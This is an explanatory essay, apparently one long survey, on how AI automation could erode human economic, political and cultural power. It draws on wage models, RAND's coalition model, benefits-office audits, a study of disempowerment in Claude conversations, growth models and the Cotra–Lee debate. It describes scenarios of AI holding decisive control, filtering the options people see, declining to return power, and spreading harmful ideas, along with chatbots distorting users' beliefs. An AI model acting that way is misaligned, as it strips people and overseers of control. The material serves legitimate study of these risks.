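At first, automation makes workers more valuable. With eight tasks automated, all 100 workers concentrate on the remaining two, and there are more than enough machines for the other eight. Each extra worker would let the economy produce half a unit more. Once the ninth task is automated, only one human task is left, and 60 people are enough to do it because there aren't enough machines to keep up with more. The other 40 work alongside the machines on automated tasks, where a person adds no more output than a machine. Since workers are interchangeable, everyone's pay falls to that level.

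With 1,000 machines instead of 500, pay would have doubled to one unit at the ninth task. Korinek and Suh describe wages as depending on a race like this between automation and capital accumulation. They also consider an economy in which people can always move up to more complex tasks, and wages there may rise forever. So the simulations do not predict a collapse. But in the example, an economist watching output and pay would see no warning before the ninth task, and would do better to look at how many tasks still need people and how quickly firms are adding machines.

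Workers' pay and bargaining power can also fall at different times. With nine tasks automated, workers earn a fifth of what they did before, but a strike by all of them would still stop production because no machine can do the tenth task. Automating that task leaves pay, output and all the figures in the table unchanged, but workers lose most of their bargaining power because a strike would then reduce output by only a sixth.

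### Who decides

A benefits office could keep all its staff on full pay and still leave every decision to AI. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), RAND researchers Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux propose a way to measure how much decision-making has passed to AI. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a matter whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. They would track how these coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. A coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member.

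In a planning committee of five people that decides by majority, any three can settle a decision, so there are ten possible minimal coalitions, all of them human. The model includes three ways AI could weaken the people on such a committee.

The simplest is to remove people, which Moon and Boudreaux call disenfranchisement. If software takes over part of the committee's work and the council abolishes two seats, two people can decide what used to require three.

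AI can also join the group. If AI systems take two of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one consists entirely of people. If AI gets a third seat, people can't decide anything without it, while the three AI systems can decide everything by themselves. The third seat therefore changes who has control, although adding it might look no more significant than adding the second.

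The last mechanism is agenda control, in which AI chooses the options that people see. All five people might keep their seats while an AI system reduces forty planning applications to the three they discuss. All ten human coalitions are intact for those three, but the committee doesn't decide the other thirty-seven. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest mechanism, because people would not know about the options they never saw. Anyone applying the model would therefore have to examine the applications that never reached the committee, as well as the votes.

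Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also fit that description, so who belongs to the coalition matters as much as how many coalitions there are. By definition, nobody outside the coalition could outvote it. Boudreaux gives further reasons why people might not get their power back. The AI systems would have to choose to return it, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be complex and expensive. The first could prevent people from regaining power at all, while the other two would make it harder. The mathematics can describe the end state, but only evidence about real institutions can show that they are heading there or could not come back.

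It is difficult to measure how far automation has gone, because an organisation chart may show a person in charge of a decision that software has in effect already made. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI's authority covers one task or many. He cares most about the trend in these measures, since each step towards automation may be reasonable by itself. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decisions, much as developers already test whether models can help with cyberattacks.

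### A benefits office that approves 99%

The override rate, or how often people reject an AI's recommendations, is easy to measure but also easy to misread. If staff who decide benefit claims accept 99% of an AI's recommendations, the recommendations may be good, or the staff may have stopped reading them.

| | Attentive staff, accurate AI | Inattentive staff, less accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 9,900 | 9,900 |
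| Recommendations overridden | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff catch | 100 | 5 |
| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 590 |

In the right-hand column, staff override the recommendation on 1% of claims roughly at random, perhaps to appear attentive. They catch 5 of the 500 errors and miss 495. They also overturn 95 correct recommendations, so 590 decisions are wrong in total, although the approval rate is 99% in both columns.

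Changes in the override rate over time are hard to interpret on their own. If overrides fall from 6% to 1% in two years, the AI may have improved or the staff may have stopped checking its decisions carefully. The time spent on each claim is a useful second clue. If ten people share the 10,000 claims over twenty working days, each has 50 a day, or about nine minutes per claim. If most approvals in the office's logs take 20 seconds, a manager has reason to worry, though 20 seconds may be enough for a simple renewal.

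Planting known errors gives a more direct answer. The office could invent 200 claims, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and mix them in with the real ones without telling the staff which are invented. One recommendation might count the same wages twice, and another might apply last year's rent limit. Attentive staff would catch nearly all 200, while staff who override 1% of recommendations at random would catch about two.

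Most offices would probably fall somewhere in between. If the staff caught 150, their catch rate would be 75%, give or take about six percentage points for chance. The office could then estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose a senior reviewer confirmed that 90 of the month's 100 overrides corrected real errors. If staff catch three in four, there were about 120 errors in total, and about 30 of them reached claimants.

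This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the office plants only obvious mistakes, its staff will seem better at catching errors than they are. The office should also include some unusual claims with correct recommendations, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It must keep the invented claims out of the payment system so that the test doesn't trigger payments or delay real ones.

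Planted errors cannot reveal agenda control. If the AI closes 2,000 applications as incomplete before anyone sees them, staff can review the rest attentively and never know. To check for this, the office could draw a random sample of all incoming applications and ask staff to decide them without seeing the AI's recommendations. Comparing the two sets of decisions would show where staff and the AI disagree, including on applications the AI would have kept from them.

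Neither test shows whether the rules are right. A staff member might catch every departure from the rent limit and never ask whether the limit is too low. If AI also drafted the rules, people could pass every test in the office and still have little influence over who receives benefits.

### Conversations with Claude

People can also hand their judgement to AI in private. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, used AI to classify the conversations and write summaries that protected users' privacy.

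One study of AI conversations defines someone as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely contains enough to establish any of these, so the study mainly measures disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would lead to one of them. At the severe level, the AI might confirm a delusion, or the user might rely on it for moral judgements or delegate many personal decisions to it.

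Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each type still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in below 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

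Sharma and colleagues found signs that some users had already been harmed. Users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later said the words weren't really theirs. The researchers consider these rates a likely lower bound, because someone who regrets taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

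These percentages are small, but they apply to a very large number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The number of people involved may be smaller, since one troubled user might have several such conversations a day.

The classifier was reasonably accurate. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, although one level can be the difference between moderate and severe. An initial filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations that needed closer examination.

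In a separate set of conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users, or the kinds of people who send feedback had changed.

In the same feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. People can evidently like an exchange that weakens their own judgement, so a government that measured the effects of AI by surveying citizens' satisfaction might get its highest scores where people had given up the most control.

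The study covers individuals in single conversations, so it can't show whether a ministry or a bank has lost control of its decisions. It also doesn't count every lost skill as disempowerment, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered. That definition is sensible for a study of personal autonomy, but a country where everyone relied on satellite navigation would still be in difficulty if the satellites failed.

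## Testing whether an automated economy needs people to grow

A strike works because production stops when people stop working. As long as that is true, workers can halt automation even if their employers and government want it to continue. They would lose this power if machines could run the economy and build more machines without human help.

Every economy puts some of its output into new equipment, which adds to later output. This loop is normally weak because someone has to operate the equipment. A bus company that doubles its fleet but hires no drivers carries hardly any more passengers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives this as the reason people consume about four-fifths of what they produce today and use most of the rest only to replace worn-out things. If AI could drive the buses, the company could spend its revenue on more buses and on chips to drive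 them, for as long as it could find passengers.

### When growth accelerates

A loop like this can grow steadily without accelerating. In an example from Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and the owners reinvest 2 of them, so inputs grow by 1%. If inputs later reach 400 units and produce 40 units of output, and the owners again reinvest a tenth, inputs still grow by 1%. If the 400 units produce 80 instead, inputs grow by 2%. Growth accelerates only if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

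The human population once grew faster as it got larger. It took 140 years to double from 800 million in 1760, then 60 years to double again, then 40. More people meant more farmers, but also more people to think of better ways to farm.

Economists often describe progress in research with a formula:

yearly gain in A = c × A^φ × R^λ

A is the level of technology. For AI software, it could be how much useful work a given stock of chips can do. R is research input, such as the number of researchers, human or AI. The constant c only sets the units.

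The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects the discovery of new technology. If φ is 0, the same research effort adds the same amount to technology each year, however much people already know. If φ is 1, the gain rises in proportion to A, so constant effort produces constant percentage growth. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, because people have already found the easier ideas.

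The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The yearly gain in A is then proportional to A^(φ+λ), and its percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). As A increases, this growth rate rises if φ + λ is greater than 1, stays constant if it equals 1, and falls if it is less than 1.

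If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, the sum is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, which economists call a singularity. No real technology could do that, and Forethought expects any acceleration to level off as it approaches physical limits. If λ is 0.4 instead, the sum is 0.9, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before.

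A modest change in one exponent therefore changes the answer, and nobody has measured either exponent precisely. Forethought combines the two into one number, r = λ/(1−φ), and progress accelerates when r is greater than 1. For AI software, it cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software research alone, 80% for chip production alone, and 90% for software, chip design and chip production together. All these figures apply only if nobody acts to slow progress.

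The formula may also overstate what large numbers of mediocre researchers can achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that in the simple model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much research AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do. More copies of a system won't help with a task that none of them can do. Even capable researchers may get in one another's way, and Epoch AI makes a related point in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

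Acceleration may also be temporary. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which AI research can amplify itself for a while and then stop doing so as further progress becomes harder. In the same model, if companies share their improvements, the whole field can be self-amplifying even when no single company is, which complicates any attempt to stop the loop one company at a time.

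### Research that pays for itself

Faster research can also raise output in the rest of the economy, and the extra income can pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where some sectors do research, others produce goods and services, and AI can automate a share of the tasks in each sector.

Two loops connect the sectors. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research speeds up progress in others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI systems to improve the software. In the economic loop, higher output raises income, which pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if neither could do so alone.

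In the model, "explosive" growth means that the growth rate keeps rising. But Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) uses the term for growth in world output of more than 30% a year, which would double output in less than three years.

In one simple simulation, the economy reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, automating only 13% would be enough for explosive growth, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. The effect also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Automating a task in chip research counts for about ten times as much as automating one in producing final goods, because chip research has historically had much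 weaker diminishing returns.

These thresholds are low partly because the model uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in which rapid growth in some tasks can make up for slow growth in others. This assumes that the work people still do won't hold back everything else. Davidson and colleagues say that their six-year simulation leaves out such bottlenecks, and that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach a singularity. They present their results as possible outcomes rather than predictions. One of them, Anton Korinek, did this research at the University of Virginia but now works at Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see the economics of AI.

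But even if the six-year result is right, the simulated economy still depends on people, who do 95% of the tasks outside software research. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, output falls to zero if any one task goes completely undone, so workers could stop explosive growth by staying at home. An economy can therefore grow extremely fast long before it can do without people.

### Factories that build factories

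To do without people, an economy would need machines for the physical work as well. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages by which this could happen. First, AI directs human workers, perhaps by watching through their phones and telling them what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, while office workers who lost their jobs to AI might double the manual workforce. In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, including making robots. In the third, microscopic machines build things much faster than large ones can.

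The first stage could mislead anyone who watches employment for signs of dependence on AI, because manual workers would be in demand to build the machines that could later replace them. Davidson and Hadshar think these workers' wages could rise, and Binder considers it plausible that more people would work in factories while an investment boom lasted.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories could reproduce their value in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one year or less. The other estimate assumes a humanoid robot costs $100,000. If it worked day and night at the pace of a very productive worker, it would do about $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Including the cost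 of new factories and the extra cost of building them quickly lengthens this to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour then shortens it to about one year.

Davidson and Hadshar describe their work as a rough research note. In the main text, they suggest that the number of robots might at first double in about a year, but the final estimate in an appendix is "a few years". They expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply, and estimate that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

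Binder makes a more detailed estimate from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. The tables show, for example, how much aluminium aircraft manufacturing uses and how much electricity aluminium smelting uses. Binder replaces the human workers with robots and chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. At that rate, physical output doubles about once a year.

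The result holds up well when Binder changes the assumptions. Robots and chips make up so little of total output that a tenfold rise in their cost hardly affects the growth rate. Output still doubles in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things. If half of all output went to people instead of into further growth, output would double every 20 months. Giving up fossil fuels would, by itself, bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

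But the calculation assumes that AI can do people's cognitive work and also control robots in a mine or on a building site, which is the hardest part. It includes no new technology, so in that respect it may underestimate how fast the economy could grow. At full speed, the economy would make machinery, materials, energy and factories, and hardly anything for people to consume. A country also couldn't start at that speed. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double from today's level, and overall production several years.

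The two estimates of about a year support each other less than they seem to, because they aren't independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for drawing their attention to the factory method, and both estimates start from today's factories. Input-output tables list a factory's purchases but omit its technicians' knowledge.

### From 1% of output to half

A sector that doubles every year can stay small long enough to seem unimportant. Suppose machines run 1% of an economy without human work, and this sector doubles every year while the rest of the economy grows by 3%.

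| Years from the start | Machine sector's share if it doubles every year | Its share if it doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 13% | 2% |
| 7 | 51% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 3% |
| 42 | over 99% | 50% |

If the machine sector doubles every year, it reaches about 13% of output after four years and overtakes the rest of the economy after about seven. If it doubles every five years, it takes about 42 years to catch up. If the government took four years to investigate, consult and pass a law, the sector would have grown to 16 times its original size with yearly doubling, and to about 1.75 times with five-year doubling.

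National growth figures would give only a little warning. In the fast case, the whole economy grows by about 4% in the first year and 5% in the second, which a government might attribute to good policy. Growth then reaches nearly 10% in the fourth year and 37% in the seventh.

The shares refer to physical output. If machine-made goods became much cheaper, the sector could produce most of the steel, vehicles and weapons while its share of spending stayed low. The example also assumes that the sector never has to wait for anything from the other 99% of the economy, such as permits, spare parts or people to repair its robots.

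### Self-sufficient AI

In Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate how soon a machine sector could stop depending on people. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it needs no human work, mental or physical, to keep increasing its own numbers. If a plague killed everyone, self-sufficient AI would still maintain its power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make more chips.

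Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what is wrong with today's robots. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots, but these aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that their AI is the main problem, in which case better AI could quickly make the existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can hold something firmly without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own cuts, whereas a robot that needs a worn-out elbow motor repaired at the factory every week isn't worth buying.

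Lee has been too optimistic about robots before. Six years earlier, he visited a university where small Starship delivery robots were bringing people lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, though he suspects repairs, human labour and thin profit margins. Once a working humanoid prototype exists, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots into use.

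Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind all the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on people who know the right settings for one particular machine. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, since chip factories can't keep up with demand. AI systems may also become good enough at learning to work out the rest by trial and error.

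Lee expects automation to stop just short of complete in many jobs. It is often cheaper to bolt a specialised robot to the floor and pay someone to bring it parts than to build a robot that can also fetch the parts itself. Companies might then automate 95% to 99% of a job and expand production while still employing a person for the rest. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these remaining tasks at about the same time, much as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions over the same period.

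Whether automation can be reversed may depend more on how many people are still needed to keep the machines running than on the date when none are. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how the number falls. Lee doubts that it could fall to a few thousand while robots still needed human help, because the work is spread across so many places. If a mine in Chile produces an essential material, somebody has to be there when the machinery jams.

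Ten million workers could stop a machine economy if enough of them refused to work, and no employer could replace them all. A thousand workers could also stop it, but they would be far easier to bribe, threaten or replace. Lee also thinks that people wearing cameras and earpieces could do the physical work of an AI-run society a decade or more before robots could. Those workers would still be essential, but they might understand too little of the system to know which jobs mattered most.

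### Laying off the customers

An economy that doesn't need people as workers may still need them as customers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas model an industry whose workers spend part of their wages on its products. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but its rivals bear most of the loss in sales.

With some of the paper's illustrative numbers, a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so a firm saves $70 by replacing the worker. The worker recovers $30 of the lost income, perhaps through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses $35 in sales. If it consists of ten equal firms, the firm that automated the task bears only $3.50 of that loss.

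Some tasks cost more to automate than others. Each firm will keep automating until the cost of automating the next task reaches $66.50, which is the $70 saving minus the firm's own lost sales. The firms would make more profit together if they all stopped at $35. Each task they automate between $35 and $66.50 reduces the industry's total profit and eliminates someone's job. Firms will automate these tasks even though they can see this, because a firm that holds back still loses sales when its rivals lay off workers, and saves nothing itself.

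Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that automating the task takes from other firms. Here the tax would be $31.50, and each firm would then choose to stop at $35. Firms would still automate the tasks that are worthwhile for the industry as a whole. The tax revenue could pay for retraining, and if displaced workers found better jobs as a result, the tax could fall.

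Other policies don't have this effect in the model. A universal basic income supports everyone's spending, but a firm benefits equally from that spending whether or not it automates the next task. A tax on profits takes the same proportion in either case, so the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable afterwards. Retraining, or giving workers shares in their firms, reduces excessive automation without eliminating it. Falk and Tsoukalas also find that more competition makes the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller part of the damage it does, whereas a monopolist would bear all of it.

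The basic model covers one industry over one period and assumes that firm owners spend none of their profits on that industry's products. If they spend some, excessive automation shrinks. If displaced workers quickly moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and a subsidy would make more sense than a tax. Taxing automation would also require measuring how many tasks each firm had automated, and firms could move production abroad. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs are not yet large enough for the effect to be easy to see.

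In this model, a shortage of customers does not by itself stop automation. Firms keep replacing workers even as their profits fall, so people could lose their jobs without the economy becoming any more likely to move away from automation.

A wider collapse in demand would need rather special conditions. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes a case in which most people have no money to buy what firms produce, and those with money already have all they want. Firms then cut production and investment, and output falls even though the economy could produce more than ever. But owners who want more data centres, mansions or rockets can sustain demand. Much of the output in Binder's economy goes to industries that build more machines, so few sales depend on households. Owners would still need a reason to keep expanding, which Binder suggests would come from competition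 between companies and between countries.

Governments and central banks can also respond. Fornaro and Wolf, in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, argue that automation can cause a slump if economic policy does not adjust. On that view, a fall in demand is partly a policy failure, and a government that wanted automation to continue could help by supporting people's spending.

### Falling wages and investment

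People also supply savings. In Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues' *Robots Are Us*, young people save out of their wages, and their savings pay for the economy's buildings and equipment. Programmers write code that remains useful for years. As the stock of old code grows, firms need fewer people to write new code, and wages fall. The next generation therefore saves less, which reduces investment. If investment falls far enough, the economy produces less than before, despite having better technology.

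In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff describes this as enriching the present generation at the expense of later ones. Benzell and colleagues find that carefully designed redistribution can prevent the decline in the model, while cruder policies, such as weakening intellectual property rights or restricting the supply of labour, can make it worse.

The result depends on who saves. In the model, older people spend their wealth before they die, so the economy relies on young people to replace it by saving from their wages. A company that owns robots can instead reinvest its profits indefinitely. If companies reinvested enough, the economy could reach "automation breakaway" and no longer need savings from wages. Falling wages could therefore slow automation early on but have little effect later, when people might be more eager to slow it.

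### The last tasks and slow organisations

Many economists expect much less growth from AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts forecasts of growth above 30% a year with the views of economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years. Some of that gap comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Binder criticizes one widely cited low estimate for in effect assuming that AI will not improve beyond its 2023 abilities. But growth could be slow even if AI becomes very capable.

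One reason growth might still need people is that the slowest tasks can hold back all the others. If building a house takes twenty equally long steps and robots do nineteen of them instantly, the house still takes a twentieth of the original time, and making the robots faster won't help. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such slow steps weak links. As Davidson and colleagues describe the argument, each extra AI worker adds less than the last as long as only people can do certain tasks, so the surge in growth fades.

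Binder accepts the arithmetic but expects someone to automate the last task before a shortage of workers limits growth. If people have to do one task in twenty, all the workers displaced from the other nineteen can move to that one, and production can grow twentyfold before it needs more of them. At one doubling a year, however, that growth takes little more than four years. The displaced workers would also have to be able to do the remaining task and be willing to move to where it is done, and former accountants may lack the skills to work at a mine in Chile.

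Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether automating the last few tasks will take years or decades. Experience with self-driving cars counts against the shorter estimate. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software could already handle about 99% of situations, but that the remaining fraction proved very hard to predict.

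The other reason to expect slow change is that organisations take time to adapt. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the speed at which AI's effects arrive will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A hospital might own an excellent diagnostic system for years before it settles who is liable for mistakes, retrains its staff and changes how it refers patients.

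Binder thinks delays like these would postpone an industrial explosion by a few years at most. AI workers may be easier to adopt than cars or railways were, because a firm can use them much as it would use newly hired skilled staff. New firms may also avoid the delays altogether by designing their factories around AI from the start. The case for slow change is stronger for hospitals, courts and schools, which new competitors can't easily replace. But a machine economy would need industries such as steel and solar panels in order to grow, and Binder's argument is the stronger one there.

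Slow adoption would give people more time to respond, but it wouldn't necessarily make automation easier to undo. An organisation that takes fifteen years to restructure around AI may take just as long to restructure around people again.

Fast growth doesn't make automation irreversible. A country whose output grew by 30% a year could still close its robot factories if people were willing to accept the loss. As long as the factories depended on a few thousand technicians, those technicians could also close them by refusing to work. Once the factories no longer needed workers, people who wanted to stop them would have to cut off their power, take them from their owners, or pass a law that the owners would obey.

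## Testing whether governments and markets still depend on people

A law against further automation works only if a government passes it and companies obey it. Governments and companies respond to ordinary people today, though imperfectly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they do so for two kinds of reasons, and that automation could remove one and weaken the other.

People influence institutions on purpose when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. They also influence institutions without trying, because institutions can't run without them. A shop needs customers with money, a tax office needs people who earn, an army needs soldiers and a newspaper needs readers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than votes and deliberate purchases. The dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

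If AI could do the work, governments and markets would no longer depend on people. People could still vote and shop, but they would have less in wages to spend, and a government would lose little by ignoring voters whose strikes no longer stopped the trains. This could happen without anyone planning it, as managers, ministers and customers each chose whatever worked better or cost less.

AI could also make institutions more effective at causing harm they already cause. If a lender earns more when borrowers misunderstand a contract, an AI system told to raise profits may come up with confusing terms faster than the lender's staff did.

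### What institutions need people for

Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn money by supplying it. The customer can pay because somebody else pays for the customer's work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so what households want largely determines what firms make. If AI did the work, most of the money would stop going to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

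People would be less able to put deliberate pressure on firms, too. A company with a harmful product may struggle to recruit good staff, but it could easily hire competent AI. Employers would have reasons besides performance to switch to AI, because anyone who hires a person must follow rules on minimum pay, safety and social security contributions, and few comparable rules apply to AI. Expectations also encourage the switch. If students think AI will take over accountancy, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will need the AI sooner.

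States need people for money, force and administration. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' reliance on their citizens did much to make states more inclusive and responsive. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Soldiers may refuse because they have relatives in the crowd, a reason that wouldn't apply to automated weapons. A government might also prefer AI officials because, if it can control them, they won't take bribes, build a personal following or resist an order on principle.

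Culture, including beliefs and customs as well as art, has always needed living people to pass it on. A belief that destroyed the communities that held it usually disappeared with them, which limited the damage. AI could remove that limit by creating and spreading ideas itself. It could also produce persuasive ideologies faster than people learn to resist them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson calls this a great point, though he disputes much of the wider argument.

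An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so Sydney entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies can take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread partly because AI systems could reproduce it easily.

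### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less and less say over what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't secure even basic needs or freedoms.

People can suffer a relative loss while growing richer, because a smaller share of a larger economy may still buy more. As an example of an absolute loss, suppose a household has an income of 100 and spends 40 on food, rent and heating. If AI companies bid for the same land and energy until those necessities cost 120, the household couldn't pay for all three, even if films and games were almost free. This absolute disempowerment could happen while national output was rising.

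| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer, but most economic activity serves AI operations | People can't afford necessities, or firms stop supplying them |
| State | Elections continue and services improve, but politicians depend on AI to draft laws and explain them | Officials and AI systems treat human decisions as errors or security risks, under laws people can't understand |
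| Culture | Human art flourishes, but as a small part of a culture that AI mostly produces | AI systems spread beliefs that harm people and no longer need human followers |

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative loss in culture with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Digital media and modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce and share more elaborate work than before, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

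Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss, since a government could point to higher incomes, less crime and better services. Relative disempowerment could also be enough to prevent people from reversing automation. People who control a small share of spending can live comfortably and still be unable to outbid, outvote or outlast those who want automation to continue.

### How one loss weakens other defences

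Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence companies, governments and public opinion have on one another can harm people as easily as help them. The state might protect people who lost their wages, and public opinion might restrain the state, but companies that profit from replacing people could use their money to influence both, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Solving the problem in one area could worsen it in another. Suppose wages disappear and a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could still eat, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their earnings. If it later restricted voting, they would have little to withhold in response. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control would guard against that, but it would also let any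 manipulation of voters affect policy more.

In the comments on his post, Davidson asks why the economy, the state and culture, which start out in good order, wouldn't keep one another that way. One of Kulveit's co-authors agrees that the economy and culture are closely linked, but sees no reason why that should stop both from going wrong. Neither side shows whether the links would prevent decline or spread it. People who kept their wealth could use it to defend their votes, but people who had lost both would find it hard to recover either. The argument that these systems would decline together therefore depends on an initial loss large enough to start the decline.

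### Countries that live on oil

No state has ever stopped needing people, but some have depended less on taxing them. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if much of its government's revenue comes from outside payments, such as oil sales. If dependence on taxpayers keeps governments responsive, these states should be less democratic than others.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. It found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. This fits the theory, because mining employs few people and governments can capture much of the profit, while farming employs many people and most of the income goes to private sellers.

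Ross also found at least limited support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax lightly and buy loyalty, so people have less reason to demand a say. They can pay for stronger security forces. And oil can make a country richer without the social and cultural changes that usually come with growth and tend to produce democracy. The link between taxes and representation is closest to Kulveit's argument, but it is disputed. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand accountability or democracy, although heavy taxes had caused revolts.

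Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the whole finding. Oil states might be undemocratic for older reasons unrelated to oil, and a comparison between countries could make those reasons look like an effect of oil. They therefore followed countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that more resource income went with less democracy in only eight and with more democracy in 19, and they saw no clear pattern in the other 26.

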